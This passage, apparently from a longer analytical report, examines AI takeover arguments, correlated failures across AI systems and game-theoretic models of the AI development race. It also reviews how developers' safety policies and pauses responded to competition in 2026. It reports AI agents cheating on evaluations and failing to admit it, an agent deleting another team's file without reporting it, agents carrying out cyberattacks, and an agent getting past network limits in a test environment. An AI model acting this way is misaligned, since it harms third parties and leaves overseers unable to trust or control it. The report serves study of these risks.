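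The size of B depends partly on what the agent can get peacefully. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, might be able to earn money and buy them. Carlsmith also considers an agent that wants just one paperclip and might take over the world to keep checking that it has made it. Even a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting the agent down and destroying the paperclip would make the takeover much less attractive.

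Older versions of the takeover argument avoid most of these trade-offs by assuming an agent capable enough to take over easily and in many ways. p is then close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly matter. C may also be small, because the agent can look for a method it does not object to. A rule against lying might not help if the agent could mislead people in ways that did not count as lying by its own definition. A weaker agent that could succeed only by deceiving people or hacking into data centres would have fewer ways around such rules.

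Carlsmith's framework therefore supports claim 3 only for some agents. An ambitious agent with few scruples, poor alternatives and an easy route to control would have reason to attempt a takeover, but an equally capable agent that was contented and had strong scruples might not. This fits Tarsney's finding that instrumental convergence predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach, but in Carlsmith's framework the agent's values matter as well as its opportunities.

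### Many systems and a single failure

Thorstad's claim 3 is stronger than premise 2 in one respect, because it covers a wide range of intelligent agents. Premise 2 requires only that some of the agents people deploy are dangerous, and one might be enough. Competition adds to this risk by increasing the number of developers and systems.

Suppose there are 50 systems, each with a 1% chance of making a dangerous bid for power. If the failures are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 39%, even though every developer could truthfully call its own system 99% safe.

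Real failures would probably be correlated. Developers who use similar training methods and data are likely to make similar mistakes, and many systems may be copies or adaptations of the same model. In the extreme case, either all 50 systems fail or none does, and the chance of any failure is only 1%.

The systems' failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their shared training methods have a flaw that gives each system a 10% chance of failing, and that otherwise none fails. Each of the 50 systems then has a 1% overall risk of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. If the flaw exists, five systems will fail on average. Compared with independent failures, shared methods make it less likely that any system fails but more likely that several fail together. That is a particular problem if people rely on some of these systems to monitor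 the others.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six frontier models and a total of 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

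More systems could also make a takeover harder, because other AI agents and their users might resist it. In Carlsmith's terms, this would lower p. Whether one failure is enough for a takeover therefore depends on how far ahead the failing system is and whether it could get other systems to cooperate. The 39% figure is the chance of at least one dangerous attempt under simple assumptions, not the chance of a successful takeover.

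### How AI agents behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). According to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI models also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

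Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents, with a level of misalignment similar to that of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, could have caused catastrophic damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His argument assumes that misalignment could stay the same as capabilities grow, while Thorstad expects more capable systems to better understand what people want.

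Research on cheating gives some evidence on this disagreement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. This counts against the idea that greater capability alone will make models cheat more, or stop them cheating. Models also failed to acknowledge their cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them, which makes Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o look less reassuring.

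The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table shows some of the results. Those for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

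| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If capable agents inevitably cheated, the rates would probably not differ this much. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on different tasks and found a lowest rate of zero. According to CyberScoop, the AISI researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques explain the differences. The models differ in many other ways, so this evidence doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that developers' choices have a large effect.

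Cheating could still be the default in another sense, because of how developers often train AI agents rather than because of what most possible goals have in common. In reinforcement learning, if the check that decides the reward has a loophole, an agent that exploits it gets at least as much reward as one that does the work. Developers who take no special care may therefore unintentionally train agents to cheat.

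Tarsney argues that when agents have a bad default tendency, it is hard to be very confident before release that training has removed it. Even the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test would mean about 8,000 cases in a million similar runs. OpenAI's models also did best in this test only a few months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The cheating rates alone don't show whether the company has improved its training since the attack or whether a test of ordinary tasks is a poor guide to rarer and more serious misconduct.

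They also do not measure power-seeking. In one Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This was careless of other people's interests, but it did not increase the agent's ability to bring about other outcomes. It would be better evidence of power-seeking if agents with many different tasks acquired money, computing capacity or access that those tasks did not require, or resisted shutdown.

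The two kinds of behaviour may still be connected. InternetUA reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious forms of misalignment. A high cheating rate could therefore be a warning sign, even when the cheating gives an agent no power.

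## Why rivals might cut safety even when both lose by it

Premise 3 holds that competition leads developers to deploy dangerous agents before they can control them adequately. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers an explanation for why a developer might do this even though a catastrophe would hurt it along with everyone else. Two developers can race even if both understand the danger and prefer that everyone slow down.

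The explanation relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If everyone at a concert stands up, nobody sees better than when they were all sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

### Two games that look alike

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how two countries could get stuck in this way. Each would lose by changing its strategy alone, but both would gain if they changed together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic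 and military tasks.

The stag hunt is a different game, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, which both prefer, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag should do the same, but one who expects the other to leave should catch a rabbit. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI race could be either game, depending on the chance of disaster. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. If only one side builds, it wins if its AI is aligned, but a misaligned AI is a disaster for both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9 and a joint pause 0.

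| Choices | Payoffs with a 5% chance of disaster | Payoffs with a 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds, one pauses | 0.5 for the builder, −1.4 for the other | −1.0 for the builder, −2.6 for the other |
| Both build | −0.45 each | −1.8 each |

With a 5% chance of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, the game becomes a stag hunt. A side that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because building alone is worth −1. If it expects the rival to build, it should build, because building is then worth −1.8 and pausing −2.6.

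The change happens when building alone is worth as much as a joint pause. If winning is worth W and disaster is worth −X, this happens when the chance of disaster is W/(W + X). That chance is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

How bad it would be to lose the race does not change the crossover, but it does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. In the 20% case, a side does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to pause. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, this threshold would rise to about 71%. So a pause could collapse even though neither side wanted to cheat, because neither was sure enough that the other would pause.

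The sides also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The less worried side will build whatever the other does, and the more worried side, if it realises this, will build as well. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider perceived risk, and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of speeding up outweigh the advantage of being first, though countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

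### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

Developers can choose how much safety work to do, as well as whether to build or pause. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

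A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team has a lead of D over the next. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by going below s − D. Winning would then be worth at most s − D to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI would succeed. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat only if

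s × (1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the rival a reason to overtake it, so its safety level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

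Both teams lose by cutting safety. In the example with a 60% chance of disaster, the leader has an expected payoff of 0.4 and the rival 0.2. If the leader had been completely safe and the rival had let it win, the leader would still have finished first, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. But the rival could not credibly promise to let the leader win. Once the leader was committed to full safety, the rival could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

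### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the lower the risk. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
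|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. One reason, when all teams know each other's capability, is that the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own, and a small lead leaves little room for safety. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

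Teams are safest when they know nothing about their position in the race. Such a team has to weigh the small chance that cutting safety will decide the race against the chance that it would have won anyway and has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. A leader that knows a rival is close behind does not face this uncertainty. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

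This is hard to turn into advice. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now test their models on public benchmarks and sell them, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead. They could still hide their unreleased systems, but secrecy has another effect in a race that continues over time.

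### When slowing down pays

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper in September, after Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. They wanted to know whether firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention.

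Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is greater than 0 but less than 1. The threshold stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparations. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster will strike if it has not struck already. A hazard rate of 0.05 a year means a chance of roughly 5% in any one year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

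A firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability increases and shrink at rate b as its rival's capability increases, where a is larger than b. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a − b. If both keep to g, the speed of the safety threshold, profits grow more slowly, at g × (a − b), but there is no risk.

Suppose the firms start level and exactly at the threshold, discount future profits at rate r and face a constant hazard h whenever they are above the threshold. Per unit of current profit, the two paths are worth

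racing together: 1 / (r + h − (a − b))

pacing together: 1 / (r − g × (a − b))

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect later profits. Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which is the case when

h > (1 − g) × (a − b)

If g is 0.5 and a − b is 0.10, even purely selfish firms would prefer a joint slowdown once the hazard exceeds 0.05.

Pacing is stable only if neither firm would gain by racing while the other paced. It is not enough that both are better off pacing than racing together. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players are better off if both show restraint than if both defect, but each would still defect. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard where pacing together becomes better than racing together. A firm that speeds up is seen immediately, and if its rival responds by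 racing, the first firm never builds up a lead and can expect only the payoff from racing together.

But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g) × a, because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. It gives up the same growth either way, but it is spared some of the damage from its rival's growth only if the rival slows down too. A firm that slows down alone also avoids the risk only until its rival catches up.

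If a is 0.30 and b is 0.20, with g still 0.5, racing is an equilibrium only when the hazard is below 0.15, and permanent pacing only when it is above 0.05. Between those values both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and firms that expect each other to race will do so, although both would earn more by pacing. A firm that slows down alone can lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.345 per unit of initial profit by racing immediately and 0.340 by holding back until the rival catches up.

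Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, but a late start works against it. Firms far above the threshold stay at risk even while they pause, because their existing systems are already dangerous. Waiting for safety research to catch up may take so long that they would rather race, which the pacing equilibrium then allows. Even a high hazard may therefore not restrain firms that begin to slow down only after safety has fallen far behind.

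The firms in this model ignore any harm to other people, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account. The model also assumes, less cautiously, that both firms always know where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A firm that believes it is below the threshold sees no risk in speeding up, while its rival may see the same step as the start of a race.

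### Hidden progress

Firms often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races during that lag while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before the rival can respond. Racing in response does not remove that lead.

Pacing remains an equilibrium at longer lags when the hazard is higher. With the numbers used above and a discount rate of 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.06 only if the lag is about eight months or less. At a hazard of 0.10, the limit is about four years, because a secret lead is worth less to a firm that may not survive to benefit from it. At hazards of 0.15 and above, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Racing together is an equilibrium at every lag, even at hazards where it would not be one if progress were visible.

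Knowing how close the race is raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, whereas secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results are compatible because the information has different uses. Armstrong and colleagues' teams decide only once, after learning how close the race is, so they cannot use that knowledge to reward restraint or punish a team that cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms already know how the race stands, and because they keep receiving information, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

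Publishing capabilities could therefore be harmful if developers cannot hold each other to an agreement, but essential if they can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an evaluator working inside the company.

### If the rival will deploy anyway

In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race because each expects the other to. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, takes this expectation as given. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I, and with probability p the AI is aligned and the country that deploys first gets a prize worth V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each country C. If the loser gets no share of the prize, a country's payoffs are

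deploy first: p × V − (1 − p) × C − I

let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p) × C

The expected harm from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever p × V is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose p is 0.8, I is 8, C is 100 and V is 20. A country that deploys first can expect to lose 12, but if it lets its rival deploy first it can expect to lose 20. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize is worth more than 35, but it is better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If C doubles to 200, the top of the range rises to 60 and the bottom stays at 10, so a greater danger makes the region larger. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not stop the race.

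The result assumes that if the first country does not deploy, the rival will, with the same risk. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0, and an expected loss of 12 would be a good reason to stop. Tan acknowledges that this assumption differs from the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries can still choose whether to start racing. The comparison also leaves out the value of time. Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes AI safer, so if the rival deployed even slightly later, the expected harm from the catastrophe would fall and no longer cancel out exactly.

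Tan's model therefore explains why a race might continue once each side is convinced that the other will not stop, but it gives much less reason to think that they must be convinced of this. The same is true of the stag hunt in the LessWrong post, where the chance of disaster affects whether a side should build if its rival pauses, but not if its rival builds.

Concern about safety can even speed up the race. In a variation on the model, a country believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. With C at 100, going first lowers the expected cost of a catastrophe by 10, by that country's own estimate. Deployment costs 8, so the country would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both sides could reason this way, though they cannot both be right about whose AI is safer.

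Sharing the prize is one way to close the region. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment benefited the two countries combined. Tan also considers making the deploying side post a bond that it would forfeit if it released an uncertified system, but admits that no one could raise the full amount, twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Monitoring has mixed effects. A country can take its time if it sees that its rival is years behind, but may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to finish.

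### How people play the race

All these models assume that players calculate well. Experiments can test how people behave in a simplified race. The ones described here use a game based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, players who ignore safety work 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Players tend to copy others who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

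If the race is short and the final prize outweighs everything else, players win prizes 1.5 times as fast when all play unsafe as when all play safe. But unsafe players keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Everyone is therefore better off if all play safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 33%. Yet an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play can spread whenever p is below about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the "dilemma zone". Below 33%, they argue, speed benefits everyone and safety rules could do harm.

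Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did.

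After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize. Winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the number of times they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two groups with higher risk, both players therefore lose heavily by racing all the way. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time:

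| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

These choices could have been reasonable. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize and adds only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the 90% group, that choice would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. The temptation to get slightly ahead was strong in every group, which may partly explain why the difference between 60% and 90% had so little effect.

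Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices was statistically significant in direct comparisons with the other groups.

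The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This could partly reflect lasting differences between pairs, since two reckless players would appear to be copying each other. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allowed for such differences, the association was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

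The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This association was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and caution against reading them as causal effects. The experiment does not establish that falling behind makes people take risks, though that may well be true.

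### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models. They compared 60 runs of each model with the choices of 340 people from the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

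GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This happens to match what would work best for two players who both stuck to one choice.

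In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, though the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

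The wording of the prompt mattered much more. When Pham and colleagues told models to play a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano's response to its position also changed. Under the more risk-tolerant descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because its earlier Unsafe choices had put it in the lead.

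It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model with this weakness could produce a plausible series of moves without weighing speed against safety. The results are therefore weak evidence about a race between companies, even one in which AI agents advised the managers.

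### From players to companies

The experiment with people is more relevant here, because people run companies. It counts against the hope that a clear risk of loss is enough to stop a race. Participants could see their own accumulated risk on screen in every round, and most of their choices were still Unsafe.

But every participant had a rival, and the researchers did not vary how intense the competition was, so they cannot say how many of the Unsafe choices it caused. Some people might have taken the faster option even when working alone towards the same prize. Adding a group without opponents would help the researchers estimate the effect of competition.

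The game also leaves out shared harm, on which the theories depend. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and did not affect the opponent, while a disaster in the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Tan harms both sides. The experiment therefore could not show whether people ignore a shared catastrophe, as Tan's calculation implies they should, or whether the thought of harming others would make them more cautious.

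Companies differ from the participants in ways that could make them more or less likely to cut safety. They can talk to each other, sign agreements and lose customers after an accident, and they answer to regulators. They also have investors to satisfy and far more to win than £2. Researchers could test some of these differences one at a time in laboratory games, for example by letting players communicate or by hiding their progress for several rounds. Finding out how often real developers have cut safety work because of a rival would require evidence about the developers' own decisions, which games cannot provide.

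## What companies and governments have done under competition

The models and experiments show how a race could lead developers to cut safety, but premise 3 is a claim about what developers do in practice. The clearest evidence for it would be a developer that dropped or shortened a safeguard and gave its rivals as the reason. Even that would not be conclusive, because a company that dropped a safeguard because it was too expensive may prefer to blame its rivals. A company that skipped a test to beat a rival would also have little reason to announce it, so the public record probably leaves out some relevant cases. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a developer that held back for a long time while its rivals carried on, even though this put it at a real disadvantage.

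### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the policy, OpenAI tracks what its models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. If a model reaches a level called High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

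The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

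OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is plausible for misuse, since a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents less harm if a terrorist can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model. But the clause does not distinguish misuse from misalignment, where the reasoning is weaker because a second agent that its developer cannot control adds a danger of its own.

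The clause also lets the least careful developer influence the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a system whose safeguards score 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If the rival later fell to 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The condition about overall risk should prevent much of this, but OpenAI itself decides whether its models meet it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

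Permission to weaken safeguards is still weaker evidence than a case in which a company actually weakened them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic has withdrawn a safety commitment that did not depend on what its rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic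 harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic describes a collective action problem much like the ones in the race models. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected that competition would force it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

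When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. One was that the risk was hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models existed before researchers finished them. The company also complained of slow government action and said that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections it had envisaged. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

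Anthropic would face the measurement problem and the hackers even without commercial rivals, so it is hard to say how much of the change competition explains. But the company put the collective action problem first in the policy itself, and Firstpost quotes a statement in which Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed in two situations:

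- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then wait until it can match or exceed their overall level of protection.

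Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation premise 3 describes. This fits the race models well. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can hold back as long as it sees its rival doing the same. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has since revised the policy, but version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

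Anthropic kept its existing protections, including safeguards to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons, and promised to publish regular reports on the models' risks. The change is good evidence that competition can make a company less willing to bind itself in advance, but it does not show that Anthropic released a dangerous agent too early.

### Companies that slowed down alone

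Unilateral restraint means slowing down or adding safeguards without a promise that rivals will do the same. There were several cases in the second half of 2026:

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of frontier models | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
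| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's first slowdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources to safety. The pause was short, and OpenAI had released Astra by early September.

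On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, an agent in a test environment used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot outside the environment. According to a Chinese news report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company paused training again and decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one. Its public products kept running as usual. OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

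The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on premise 3, because that premise covers releasing agents as well as training them. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers would pay for persistence, so OpenAI was holding back a commercially useful improvement.

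Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, from November to January. Amodei might extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

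### What the slowdowns cost

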